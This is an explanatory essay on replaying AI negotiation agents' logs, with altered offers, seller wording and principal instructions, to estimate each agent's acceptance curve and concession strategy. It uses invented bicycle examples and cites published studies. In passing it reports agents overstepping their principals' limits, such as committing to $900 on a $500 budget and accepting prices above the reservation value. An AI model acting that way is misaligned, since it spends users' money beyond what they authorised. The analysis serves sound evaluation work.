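# Replaying AI negotiations with altered offers, messages and instructions to recover the agent's decision rule

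## What a negotiation log records and what a replay changes

An AI negotiating agent is a program, built around a language model, that bargains on behalf of a person or firm. The user gives it instructions in ordinary language, such as what to buy and how much to spend, and the agent writes the messages, makes the offers and decides when to accept. People already use such agents to negotiate household bills. Clubic's *Les agents IA qui négocient vos factures pourraient coûter des milliards* describes an engineer whose ChatGPT agent chatted with Verizon's customer service for a little over an hour and got him an internet plan at $69.99 instead of $94.99. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents closed 186 deals among the company's employees with no human approval.

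The *principal* is the person or firm that instructs the AI agent, called the *delegate*. The delegate bargains with a *counterparty*, which may be a human or a machine. The *log* records everything the delegate received and produced during a bargaining session. In a *replay*, an investigator restores the log up to a chosen turn, the *branch point*, changes one thing there and runs the delegate again. The aim is to recover the delegate's decision rule, which is how it gets from its instructions and the counterparty's offers to its next move.

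### The terms of a bargain

In an invented example, a buyer tells a delegate to pay up to $900 for a used bicycle. The seller asks $1,000, and the delegate offers $700. The seller comes down to $920, and the delegate goes up to $780. The seller then writes "$850, final offer", and the delegate accepts. This exchange follows the alternating-offers protocol, in which two parties take turns making offers until one accepts.

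A party's *reservation price* is the worst price at which it still prefers a deal to no deal. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) defines reservation value in nearly the same words. The reservation price depends on the party's *outside option*, meaning what it has if the talks fail. If another shop sells an identical bicycle for $870, the buyer has no reason to pay this seller $890, so her reservation price is $870 whatever limit she typed. If her only alternative is a long walk to work, her reservation price may well be above $900. The limit in the instructions is therefore the principal's report of her reservation price, and she may have reported it carelessly.

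The *zone of possible agreement* runs from the seller's reservation price, the least the seller would take, to the buyer's, the most the buyer would pay. It exists only if the buyer's reservation price is at least as high as the seller's. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the buyer's gain from a deal at price *p* as *r*<sub>buyer</sub> − *p* and the seller's as *p* − *r*<sub>seller</sub>, and sets both to zero if the parties fail to agree. Suppose the bicycle seller would have taken $800. The buyer's limit is $900, so the zone is $100 wide, and a price of $850 gives each side $50. If the seller instead meant the words "final offer" and would have taken nothing below $850, the zone runs from $850 to $900 and the buyer got all of it. The delegate's log doesn't show which case is true because it doesn't include the seller's reservation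 price.

A *concession strategy* is the rule by which a party changes its offers over time and in response to the other side's offers. Vente and colleagues treat what to bid and what to accept as separate questions. A delegate's *acceptance threshold* is the worst price it will accept at a given turn, which can be stricter than its reservation price while better offers may still come. For example, a delegate that could pay $900 may refuse $880 in the first round because a better offer is likely to follow. Time pressure affects both bidding and acceptance. A common way to model it is to multiply the value of a deal by δ<sup>*t*</sup>, where *t* runs from 0 at the start of the talks to 1 at the end and δ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.5, a $50 gain at the end is worth only $25 at the start, so the party has reason to take a middling offer early.

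### What the log alone shows

The bicycle log shows only that the delegate found $850 acceptable at the last turn, after that particular exchange. The delegate's threshold at that turn was therefore at least $850, but it could have been $851 or $900, and the log doesn't narrow the range.

The earlier refusals are weak evidence that the delegate was following the buyer's limit. Both asks, $1,000 and $920, were above the limit, so a delegate that followed its instructions had to refuse them. But a delegate that ignored the limit might also have refused them as a tactic, because sellers usually come down, and the log would be the same. The delegate's own bids of $700 and $780 don't mark a boundary either, since a bid shows where a party would like to end up but little about where it would stop.

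The delegate's concession strategy is equally uncertain. It raised its bid once, by $80. It may add $80 every round, match the seller's last cut (also $80), or close 40 per cent of the gap between its last bid and its limit (again $80). It may have accepted $850 because the price was below its limit, because the seller had called it final, or because it was the midpoint between the previous two offers.

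A log may contain an agent's price limit in plain text, but the agent may not act on that number, so its decision rule still has to be recovered. *AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026), a test bed of more than 110 negotiation tasks, writes each agent's reservation price into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation, along with an order to keep it confidential. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a simulated purchase in which the buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and the agent committed to $900. Such lapses look rarer in stronger models. In *AgenticPay*, the rate at which agents proposed prices outside the acceptable bounds was zero for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and 10.8 per cent for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

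Even if a delegate always obeyed its limit, most of its decision rule would still be unknown. A delegate with a ceiling of $900 might accept any price under $900 at once, or it might hold out for $800. Zhang and colleagues gave 13 agents a reservation value as a hard limit, left the rest of their bargaining behaviour open, and ran each of them through the same 1,800 episodes against the same simulated counterparties. Nearly all the leading models closed the deals that were possible, but they captured different shares of the available gain, so something other than the limit must have produced those differences.

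### Why a delegate can go back to an earlier turn

A language model processes text as tokens, which are typically words or parts of words. To produce a turn, the surrounding software gives the model the instructions, the description of the bicycle, and every offer and reply so far. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end of the turn.

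After the seller's "$850, final offer", the model might assign a probability of 0.8 to words that begin an acceptance and 0.2 to words that begin another counteroffer (the figures are made up). One token sampled early in the reply can determine whether there is a deal, because every later token depends on those already sampled.

Liu and colleagues write this down compactly for a buyer's message in round *t*:

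*m<sub>t</sub>* ~ π( · | *b*, *v*, *x*, *h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> )

Here *b* is the buyer's private information, including the limit, *v* is the product, *x* is the market context, *h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is the dialogue so far, and ~ means "drawn from". π is the delegate's *policy*, which assigns a probability to each possible message given those inputs. This policy is the decision rule that a replay is meant to uncover. Zhang and colleagues define a policy similarly, as a map from what the agent knows to what it does, but they add the agent's belief about what kind of counterparty it faces as an input. A log records this belief only if the delegate stated it. To measure it, Zhang and colleagues had to ask the agents to report it.

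Replay is possible because the model carries nothing but text from one turn to the next. Its weights, the numbers set by training, don't change during the negotiation. If an investigator restores the text as it stood before the seller's last message, the delegate is back in its old position, with no trace of how the sale ended. A human broker asked whether she would have taken $870 would answer with hindsight, because she remembers the seller's last words and the price she got. The investigator can present the $870 offer to the delegate a hundred times, and it will have no memory of the earlier runs, though identical text may produce different tokens each time.

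Before a replay can start, the log must hold every input that could affect the next turn. This includes the dialogue, which the memory in Liu and colleagues' system stores as a list of entries, each with the speaker's role, the content and the round number. The log also needs the exact wording of the system prompt and of the principal's instructions, the results of any tools the delegate used, such as a search for the going price of similar bicycles, and any notes or private reasoning that the software fed back to the delegate on later turns. It should record the exact model version and the sampling settings, including the *temperature*, which controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. It should also record the program around the model, because the same sentence from a delegate could close a sale under one program but not under another. In Liu and colleagues' market, a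 deal exists when both sides propose the same price, and a separate piece of software reads the price from each message. Zhang and colleagues give the agent an explicit choice to offer, accept or reject.

### Three things to change

The simplest change is to the offer. The investigator restores the bicycle log up to the seller's last message, replaces "$850, final offer" with "$870, final offer", and lets the delegate answer. Repeating this at $890 and $910 would begin to show how high the delegate would have gone at that turn. Changing an earlier offer can help show how the delegate makes concessions. If the seller's second ask had been $950 instead of $920, a delegate that matches the seller's cuts would have bid $750, while one that adds a flat $80 would still have bid $780.

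A second kind of replay keeps the price and changes the counterparty's words. The seller now writes "$850, but I have some flexibility", or simply "$850". If the delegate makes a counteroffer where it had earlier accepted, the acceptance depended on the claim that the price was final. This replay tests whether the delegate responds only to what the counterparty offers or also to how the counterparty talks. The two are easy to confuse in a real negotiation, because a seller who sounds firm has often stopped conceding. Zhang and colleagues separate them in their simulated counterparties. In each round, the simulator sets the counterparty's decision and price, along with a pair of cues for tone and posture that shape the wording of the message but don't change the decision or price. Some of their counterparties use language that reflects their real stance, while others use language that reveals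 little about it. Rewriting the seller's sentence while keeping the price at $850 applies the same separation to a single logged turn.

The third change is to the principal's instructions, and it shows how they affected what the delegate did. A replay can test whether the delegate would still have paid $850 if the buyer had set a limit of $860 or $1,200, or had added that she was in no hurry. Principals are likely to care most about this change, since the instructions are the only part of the log they wrote. It can also distinguish between rules that predict the same bids when only an offer changes. If the limit had been $1,000 and the bidding had still opened at $700, a delegate that closes 40 per cent of the distance to its limit would have bid $820 next, while one that adds a flat $80 would still have bid $780.

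Changing the instructions is more awkward than changing an offer, because they come first and every later turn depended on them. If an investigator edits the limit and replays only the last turn, the delegate sees a slightly false history in which it bid $700 and $780 under a limit it didn't have at the time. The investigator can instead start again from the first turn. The re-runs in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), where staff varied the models and instructions of agents that traded books, covered whole trading sessions. But the recorded seller's lines stop making sense once the delegate opens at $600 instead of $700. A replayed offer has the same problem if the delegate refuses it, because the log contains no reply to that refusal. In both cases, a person, a script or another model has to supply the seller's replies.

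Zhang and colleagues separated the reasons an agent falls short of the best possible policy by running agents in the same episodes against the same counterparties and varying only what the agents knew. In one condition, the agent had to infer the counterparty's type from prices and messages. In the second, it received the correct probabilities over types, and in the third, the type itself. The improvement from the first condition to the second measures how much the agent lost through poor inference, and the further improvement in the third measures how much it lost to the remaining uncertainty. Any remaining gap between the agent and the best possible policy comes from failing to act well on information it already had. Zhang and colleagues could compute that policy only because they had written the counterparty themselves, and an investigator with a log from a real sale has no such access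 to the seller.

### Where opinions divide

There are four main arguments about what replays can establish, most of them from work on bargaining, causal inference, language-model negotiators and algorithmic auditing that was not about negotiation logs. The first is that replays can measure the agent's decision rule. The second is that a replay is a true counterfactual only if the investigator holds chance fixed. The third is sceptical and holds that the agent may have no fixed rule to measure. The fourth is practical and holds that a user needs only the smallest change that would have flipped the outcome. The arguments differ on three questions: whether the replayed agent is the same agent that negotiated, whether the outcome depends on the user's instructions or on the model, and whether the agent's own account of its decision can replace a replay.

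## The case that replayed offers reveal a reservation price

If an investigator can return a delegate to the moment before it accepted $850, she can ask for more and see whether it still accepts, instead of inferring how much more it would have paid. Economists have wanted to do this with people for decades, and two procedures they invented show what a replay can add.

### How economists ask people for their limits

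The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the *strategy method* in 1967. Instead of responding only to the other player's actual move, as in an ordinary experiment, each subject gives a response to every possible move before learning which one the other player made. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Under the strategy method, she fills in a table with her answer to an offer of 10 per cent, 20 per cent and so on, and the lowest offer she accepts is her threshold. The experimenter gets her whole rule in one sitting, including her answers to offers that no proposer would have made.

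Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure in 1964 that gives a buyer an incentive to state her true limit. The buyer names the most she would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If her figure is at least as high, she buys the item at the drawn price. Otherwise there is no sale. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) writes the rule as a sale whenever *v̂* ≥ *p*, where *v̂* is the buyer's stated value and the price *p* is drawn uniformly between a minimum and a maximum.

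Suppose a bicycle is worth $900 to the buyer and she says $950. This changes the result only if the drawn price falls between $900 and $950, where she overpays. At $930, for example, she pays $30 more than the bicycle is worth to her. If she says $850, the result changes only for prices between $850 and $900, where she misses a good purchase, such as a $20 gain at $880. At every other price she does as well as if she had said $900, so no other figure can beat it. *PRISM-X* (2026) explained the same reasoning in plain language to participants bidding for subscriptions to AI models, with the provider's cost in place of the random price.

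The procedure depends on the buyer having something to lose, but experimenters sometimes omit that condition. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) took bids of up to $15 for AI-written text and explained the rules to the bidders, but never carried out the payments. A language model has no money to lose in any case, and the maximum it states can be a poor guide to the prices it will accept. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models a survey that economists use to value cleaner rivers and lakes. Each model advised a household on whether to vote for a clean-up policy at a given annual tax. When asked instead for the highest acceptable tax, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave median answers ranging from $575 to $1,650 a year. Yet it had recommended a yes vote every time at $3,000, for a household with a lower income.

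A replay puts an offer to the delegate in the middle of a negotiation, as the seller did, and the delegate accepts or doesn't, without having to state a price. Replaying also avoids a problem that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak needed a random draw to solve. If an experimenter offers a person the bicycle at $925, hears a refusal and comes back with $887, the person soon learns that refusing lowers the price, and her later refusals no longer show her limit. A restored delegate has no record of the $925 offer, so it can't learn to hold out against the experimenter.

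### What a single negotiation leaves open

Without replays, an observer has to infer what the parties want from the offers they happened to make. Designers of automated negotiators call this *opponent modelling*. The agent in *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (Buron, Guessoum and Ductor, 2019) predicts its opponent's next offer by extrapolating statistically from earlier ones. To estimate what the opponent wants, it starts with a set of guesses and raises the probability of those that fit the offers so far. This estimate assumes that the opponent concedes at a roughly constant rate.

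Some such assumption is unavoidable, because different limits can produce the same offers. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024) gives an example in which Bo can make one dinner proposal to Ace. On a scale from 0 to 1, Bo values sushi at 0.9 and fast food at 0.3, and he thinks Ace will accept sushi with probability 0.2 and fast food with probability 0.9. With no fallback, fast food has the higher expected value, 0.27 against 0.18. If Bo has a meal in the freezer worth 0.2 to him, sushi becomes the better proposal, at 0.34 against 0.29, because he loses less if Ace refuses. But Bo would also propose sushi with an empty freezer if he thought Ace would accept it with probability 0.35, since 0.9 × 0.35 is about 0.32. An observer who sees only the proposal therefore can't tell whether Bo has a fallback or thinks Ace is more likely to accept sushi.

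Economists who study human bargaining face the same difficulty, even with far more data. Freyberger and Larsen (2024), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, analysed 12,012 negotiations over 36 products on eBay, where buyers can answer a list price with a lower offer. They began with weak assumptions that are hard to dispute. For example, a seller who offers or accepts $80 presumably values the item at no more than $80, so the lowest price she offers or accepts is a ceiling on her value. They then tried to estimate how often a deal was possible because the buyer valued the item more than the seller did. They could conclude only that this share was somewhere between the share of negotiations that ended in a sale and 100 per cent, which the sales figures already showed.

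To narrow the range, Freyberger and Larsen had to assume more about how people bargain. Their strongest assumptions, such as a buyer's value being unrelated to the seller's first price, sometimes produced a lower bound above the upper bound, so they were false for those products. Milder assumptions, such as that people who make higher offers tend to have higher values, gave usable results. For one popular phone, a deal was possible in at least 50.8 per cent of negotiations, but only 27.6 per cent ended in a sale. Freyberger and Larsen also checked their estimated bounds against prices that some sellers had secretly given eBay so that it could accept or decline offers automatically, and the bounds were consistent with those prices.

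Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied about 265,000 negotiations between used-car dealers and their suppliers. He notes that a single negotiation may not give both an upper and a lower bound on a party's value, so he bounded the distribution of values across all sellers instead. For buyers, he used the auction that came before the bargaining. Larsen and Zhang (2021) inferred individual sellers' values in the same trade from the secret reserve price each seller chose, which is closer to asking the seller directly.

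These methods pool thousands of negotiations, and most of their results describe a market. The bicycle buyer wants to know about one delegate in one sale. In her log, the delegate accepts $850 and never refuses a price below her limit. A replay can show whether the delegate accepts or refuses prices the seller never offered.

### From one answer to an acceptance curve

The investigator replays the seller's "$850, final offer" with a different price each time and records whether the delegate accepts. If the delegate always gave the same answer to the same text, the quickest way to find its threshold would be *bisection*. She starts with an interval that contains the threshold, tests the price at its midpoint, keeps the half that contains the threshold, and repeats. The lower end is $850, which the delegate accepted in the log. The upper end might be $1,000, after one replay to confirm that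 the delegate refuses that price at the last turn as well as at the first. Suppose the true threshold is $900. The delegate refuses $925, accepts $887.50, refuses $906.25, accepts $896.88 and refuses $901.56. After *k* answers, the $150 interval has shrunk to 150/2<sup>*k*</sup> dollars, which is $4.69 after these five.

Most delegates draw their words at random, which makes bisection unreliable. One unlucky refusal at $887.50 would lead the investigator to rule out every higher price, including the threshold, and no later step would test those prices again. She therefore runs the delegate many times at each of several prices and plots the share of runs in which it accepts, called the *acceptance curve*. Bisection is still useful for finding, with few runs, the region where the answers start to vary, which is where repeated runs are most useful.

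If the delegate accepts in a share *s* of *n* independent runs, the standard error of that share is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). With 20 runs and a share near one half, this is about 11 percentage points, so if the measured share is 50 per cent, the true share could easily be 40 or 60. A hundred runs would cut the error to 5 points. Alexander and Kling used ten runs at each tax level, which gave a standard error of about 15 points.

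Fitting one curve to all the prices makes better use of the runs than reading each price separately. Alexander and Kling used the standard form for yes-or-no questions about a price, the logit:

Pr(accept at price *p*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(α − β*p*)</sup>)

The fitted β sets how steeply acceptance falls as the price rises, and the ratio α/β is the price at which the delegate accepts half the time. Alexander and Kling also scored their models by a cruder rule, the lowest price at which fewer than half the answers were yes, and most of their conclusions held under both methods. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) fitted a related model to the choices of AI travel assistants to estimate how much they would pay for features of a trip.

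The investigator also needs runs in which she changes nothing. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) included such runs in a game where AI players discuss and vote under hidden roles. The experimenters played 30 games, saved the state of play at the start of each game day, and replayed each day both with one speaker's wording changed and with it intact. They included the intact replays because the model could answer the same prompt differently even at its least random setting. In the bicycle case, the unchanged replay is the one at $850. If the delegate accepted that offer in only half of those runs, the logged sale would have been partly due to chance.

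No published study appears to have replayed a language-model negotiator's log to bracket its reservation price. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that present models with a fixed list of offers outside any real negotiation. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models this way in an ultimatum game over 100 points. Each model responded twenty times to each of nine offers, which ranged from 10 to 50 points. In one version of the game, a responder that refused got nothing. In the other, it got 40 points, so it should refuse any lower offer.

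Only one model, R1-Distill, set its threshold at 40 points, the amount it would have received for refusing. It refused offers of 10 to 37 points more than 95 per cent of the time and accepted offers of 40 and above. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. Three models showed no threshold in the altered game, and one of them accepted an offer of 10.

Most of these differences would not have shown up without the fixed list of offers. In Bin Tareaf's original design, each model answered offers from a copy of itself, and seven of the nine models never received an offer between 30 and 40 points. Only offers in that range could show whether a model was following the payoffs or a remembered human habit of refusing less than about a third. The overall refusal rate didn't distinguish these two rules either.

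The method exposed the poor performance of Bin Tareaf's models, so that performance isn't a failure of the method. His models were also small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Alexander and Kling found clearer curves in newer and larger models. At a $75,000 household income, Claude Sonnet 5 voted yes in none of its runs at the top tax of $3,000, and GPT-5.6 Terra voted yes in 8 per cent. But Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round runs, at every price. A flat curve like Haiku's has no midpoint, so an investigator can tell at once that she hasn't found a limit.

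### The bicycle delegate at the last turn

Suppose the investigator runs the bicycle delegate 20 times at each of six prices, always with the words "final offer", and gets these invented results:

| Seller's final offer | Acceptances out of 20 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $850 | 20 | 100% |
| $870 | 19 | 95% |
| $890 | 15 | 75% |
| $900 | 12 | 60% |
| $910 | 5 | 25% |
| $930 | 1 | 5% |

The share falls below one half between $900 and $910, and linear interpolation puts the crossing at about $903. A logit curve fitted to all six rows gives a midpoint of about $901, with a standard error of about $2.50. The 120 runs are therefore enough to estimate the midpoint to within a few dollars, but not to tell whether it is above or below the buyer's $900 limit.

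The shape of the curve also matters more to the buyer than its midpoint. She told the delegate to pay up to $900. A delegate that treated this as a hard limit and wanted any deal within it would accept every offer up to $900 and none above it. This one accepted $910 in five of 20 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of about 9 to 49 per cent. Zhang and colleagues class an acceptance beyond the reservation value as a critical violation. The delegate also refused $890 a quarter of the time, and each of those refusals would lose the buyer a deal worth $10 to her.

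On the fitted curve, acceptance drops from 90 per cent to 10 per cent between about $880 and $922. Reporting only the $901 midpoint would make this delegate look the same as one that always accepted offers below $901 and always rejected offers above it, although the buyer would have good reason to prefer the second. The log contained no sign of the overspending either, because the seller never made an offer of $910.

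The counts describe the delegate's working limit, which may differ from the buyer's own reservation price. They also come from only one branch point and one wording. A different opening price earlier in the talks might have moved the curve, an effect known as anchoring.

### Why a refusal doesn't show the reservation price

At the first turn, the same delegate with the same limit could refuse $850, and it would be right to. A buyer with reservation price *r* gains *r* − *p* if she accepts a price *p*. If she refuses, the talks go on, and she can expect some average gain from what follows. Call that *V*. She should accept only if

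*r* − *p* ≥ *V*

so the highest price she should accept is *r* − *V*. This is her acceptance threshold, and it is below her reservation price whenever *V* is more than zero.

Florijn and colleagues give a formula for the expected value of a planned series of bids. The negotiator multiplies the value of each bid by the probability that the talks reach that bid and the other side accepts it, then adds up the results. She also adds the value of her fallback, multiplied by the probability that every bid fails. For the bicycle buyer, the fallback is worth zero because *r* − *p* already measures her gain relative to having no deal.

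Say that her limit is $900 and that she plans to bid $780 and then $840. She thinks the seller will accept $780 with probability 1/4 and, if he refuses that, will accept $840 with probability 2/3. The first bid would gain her $120 and the second $60, so

*V* = (1/4 × $120) + (3/4 × 2/3 × $60) = $30 + $30 = $60

Her threshold at the opening turn is therefore $840. If the seller opens at $850, she should refuse, because accepting would gain her $50 and waiting would gain her $60 on average. An investigator who replayed that turn and inferred from her refusal that the buyer's limit was below $850 would underestimate it by more than $50.

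This problem also arises in auctions, where a bidder who can try again in a later auction has reason to drop out of the current one below her true value. *Partial Identification of the Valuation Distribution in Sequential English Auctions* (2026) shows in simulations that bounds on bidders' values are wrong if the analyst ignores the later auctions.

An acceptance is easier to interpret than a refusal. The buyer can always walk away with nothing, so *V* can't be negative and her threshold can't be above her reservation price. If she is acting sensibly, accepting $850 at any turn shows that her reservation price is at least $850, whatever she expected from the rest of the talks. Refusing $850 shows that her reservation price is at most $850 only if she expected to gain nothing by continuing.

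An investigator can measure the delegate's acceptance curve at the opening turn and again at a final offer. If the midpoints are $840 and $901, the delegate behaves as if it expected to gain about $60 by continuing to negotiate. Buron and colleagues distinguish agents that accept anything above a fixed threshold from agents that weigh an offer against what they expect to get later. A buyer's delegate with a fixed threshold would produce the same curve at both turns.

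Some language-model buyers seem to follow something close to a fixed threshold. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyer agents with budgets at or above the retail price tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below the budget. They won smaller reductions than agents with tight budgets, and the gap between the best and worst average reductions was nearly 9 percentage points. For such an agent, even a replay of an early turn would come close to finding its limit. But the investigator can't know in advance that an agent behaves this way, so she still needs the final-offer replay to measure the limit.

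### Making a final offer believable

The threshold equals the reservation price only if the delegate believes that refusing will end the talks. The simplest way to suggest this is to have the seller say so, as the seller in the bicycle log already does with "$850, final offer". But sellers often say that and then lower their price, so the delegate may not believe it.

Suppose the delegate thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the seller is bluffing, and that it could expect to gain $60 if he is. Then *V* is a quarter of $60, or $15, and the threshold is $885 instead of $900. More generally, if *d* is the probability the delegate assigns to a bluff and *G* is what it could then expect to gain, its threshold is *r* − *dG*. Doubt always lowers the measured price, so the midpoint from a final offer the delegate doubts is at best a lower estimate of the reservation price.

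The investigator can make the ending more credible by writing it into the rules. The replayed prompt could state that this is the last round, that the delegate may only accept or refuse, and that a refusal closes the negotiation. The program around the delegate can enforce this by removing the option to make a counteroffer. The investigator can then run the same prices with and without these rules. If the curve stays where it was, the delegate probably already believed the seller's claim that the offer was final. If it moves up by $15, the delegate had been refusing some prices it would otherwise have accepted because it doubted that claim.

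The investigator has to word the notice carefully. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), each agent's prompt from turn 31 includes an announcement of the final round and an instruction to accept any offer that leaves the agent better off than its reservation value. That instruction is sensible for closing deals, but it would spoil a measurement. It would show how well the delegate follows an order to accept, which may differ from what the delegate would have done with the buyer's instructions alone. A neutral notice would state the rule about refusals and leave the decision to the delegate.

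Even a neutral notice is a second change to the log. The delegate persuaded the buyer to accept $850 after the words "final offer", which no rule enforced. The replay with the rule gives the better estimate of the delegate's limit, while the replay with the original words shows what it would have done in the actual sale if the seller had asked for more. A buyer deciding whether to trust the delegate again would want both results.

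### What the seller would pay to know

The same curve would be valuable to the seller. He got $850 from a buyer whose stated limit was $900. If the delegate had reliably paid up to that limit, a seller who could run these replays would have known to hold out for up to $50 more.

This delegate's answers vary, so the seller would have to weigh a higher price against the risk of losing the sale. Suppose he would have taken $800 and can make one final offer. At $850, he gains $50 for certain. At $890, he gains $90 three times out of four, or $67.50 on average. At $900, the average is $60, and at $910 only $27.50. Of the six prices in the table, $890 is his best, slightly ahead of $870. Knowing the curve would raise his expected gain by $17.50 and cut the buyer's from $50 to $7.50. The remaining $25 of the buyer's loss would come from failed sales and benefit neither side.

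Sellers already use bargaining to find out what each buyer will pay. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that the most successful AI sellers in its tests started far above cost and lowered their price gradually, so that different buyers paid different prices. By conceding quickly, some buyers showed how much they would pay and kept less of the gain. Finding a buyer's limit this way takes several rounds, and a seller who pushes too far can lose the deal. A seller who could replay the negotiation could push as far as he liked without the buyer knowing.

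Reading the conversation reveals less than replaying it, at least when the buyer has given her delegate a number. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI agent shop for headphones for consumers whose true maximum ranged from $50 to $500. A second model then estimated that maximum from the conversation. When the shopping agent had only a description of the consumer, such as a consultant who takes long flights, the estimates rose by a dollar for every dollar increase in the true maximum. When it had a budget figure and an order to keep it confidential, they rose by only 21 cents, and the average error was $92. The bicycle delegate had a figure, so a seller would probably have learned little from studying its messages, while replays could have brought him within a few dollars of that figure.

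Vente and colleagues note that negotiating agents often keep their acceptance rules secret for this reason, and that a good agent should be predictable to its user but not to its opponent. Replays can achieve this if only the user can run them. The seller already has the conversation but lacks the instructions, any private reasoning, the model version and the settings. A seller who guessed the model might still try it with a range of made-up limits. A buyer who hands over the full log to settle a complaint about one sale also lets the seller work out how far to push the same delegate next time.

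## The case that replayed counterparties reveal a concession strategy

An acceptance curve shows a delegate's limit, but not how its bids approach that limit. Two delegates with the same $900 limit can pay different prices if one concedes early and the other holds out. To recover this part of the decision rule, an investigator has to vary the seller's behavior, usually over several turns, and compare the delegate's bids.

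### Conceding by the clock and conceding in reply

Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998) classified concession strategies in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, and later work on automated negotiators builds on their classification. Their example was a British Telecom process for preparing customer quotes, in which software agents for different departments and suppliers bargained over the price, quality and timing of each other's work.

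Under a *time-dependent* strategy, a party's offer depends only on how much of the available time has passed. If a buyer's lowest bid is *min* and her limit is *max*, her bid at time *t* is

bid(*t*) = *min* + α(*t*) × (*max* − *min*)

where α is the share of the range she has given up so far. It reaches 1 at the deadline *T*, when she bids her limit. The best-known form of α is a power law:

α(*t*) = κ + (1 − κ) (*t*/*T*)<sup>1/β</sup>

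The constant κ sets the opening bid. A buyer who opens at her minimum has a κ of 0, which leaves α(*t*) = (*t*/*T*)<sup>1/β</sup>. The exponent β sets the shape of the curve. When β is 1, the buyer concedes the same amount every round. When it is below 1, she barely moves until the deadline is close and then concedes quickly, which is called *Boulware*. When it is above 1, she gives up most of the range early and is called a *Conceder*.

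Suppose the bicycle buyer opens at $700 and has a limit of $900. Halfway to the deadline, she would bid $706 if β were 0.2, $800 if it were 1, and $841 if it were 2. She would bid $900 at the deadline with any of these values. *Unanimously acceptable agreements for negotiation teams in unpredictable domains* (2016) used 0.2 for its Boulware opponents and 2 for its Conceder opponents.

A *behaviour-dependent* strategy responds to the other side's moves, usually by imitating them. In the absolute version of tit-for-tat, if the seller cuts his price by $40, the buyer raises her bid by $40, give or take a small random amount. In the relative version, she multiplies her last bid by the ratio of the seller's previous price to his latest one. She can also average over several recent moves, or copy a move from a few turns back.

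Faratin and colleagues also let an agent combine strategies. It computes one bid based on time and another by imitating the other side, takes a weighted average, and can change the weights during the talks. Their agents accept an offer when it is better for them than the counteroffer they were about to make, so an agent's concession strategy also sets its acceptance threshold at every turn.

A language-model delegate contains no such formula unless its developer added one, so these equations can only summarise its behaviour, perhaps badly. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) fits a tanh curve instead, arguing that a single exponent can't describe a negotiator who is rigid, then flexible, then rigid again. The paper's notation also inverts the exponent, so values above 1 mean holding out.

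### One log that fits both

The bicycle log has only two bids, so suppose the sale had taken more rounds. The seller asks $1,000, $960, $920 and $880, and the delegate counters in turn with $700, $740, $780 and $820. The seller then asks $840 and the delegate accepts.

A time-dependent strategy fits this log exactly. With an opening bid of $700, a limit of $900, a deadline five rounds later and a β of 1, the delegate raises its bid by $40 each round. Its next bid would have been $860, so it accepted $840. Absolute tit-for-tat fits the log equally well. The seller cut his price by $40 each time, the delegate matched him, and its next bid would again have been $860. An investigator who fitted the power law to these bids would find no error and might still be wrong about the delegate. The log does exclude some rules, such as relative tit-for-tat, which would have answered the cut from $1,000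 to $960 with a bid of about $729 instead of $740.

A single log can be more informative when it covers many more rounds. Li, Murukannaiah and Jonker (2021), in *A Data-Driven Method for Recognizing Automated Negotiation Strategies*, trained a neural network to recognise which of ten strategies an opponent was using. Eight came from finalists in an annual competition for negotiating agents, and the other two were a Boulware strategy and one that made random counteroffers. When the network was given the range of preferences the opponent might have, it was right 39 per cent of the time after 20 rounds and 66.6 per cent after 80, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. After 100 rounds, it was right 91.9 per cent of the time. When Li and colleagues trained it on one kind of negotiation and tested it on another, accuracy after 100 rounds ranged from about 40 to 72 per cent.

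Li and colleagues suggest that the jump at the end came from tough strategies, which differ most in their last few bids, and a sale that closes early never reaches those bids. The network also had a much easier task than the investigator, since it only had to pick from ten strategies it had already seen. Li and colleagues point out that no method can separate strategies that behave the same way in a given negotiation, but an investigator with replays can choose a negotiation in which they behave differently.

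She branches after the $700 bid and replaces the seller with one of two scripts. In one, a stubborn seller repeats $1,000 every round, and in the other, a yielding seller cuts his price by $60 every round.

| Seller's next two prices | Bids if the delegate follows the clock | Bids if it matches the seller's cuts |
|---|---|---|
| $960, $920 (as logged) | $740, $780 | $740, $780 |
| $1,000, $1,000 (stubborn) | $740, $780 | $700, $700 |
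| $940, $880 (yielding) | $740, $780 | $760, $820 |

The replays can also measure how much the delegate mixes imitation with the clock. If it gives imitation a weight *w* and the clock 1 − *w*, its first bid will be 60*w* dollars higher against the yielding seller than against the stubborn one. Average first bids of $745 and $730 would therefore mean that *w* is 15/60, or 0.25.

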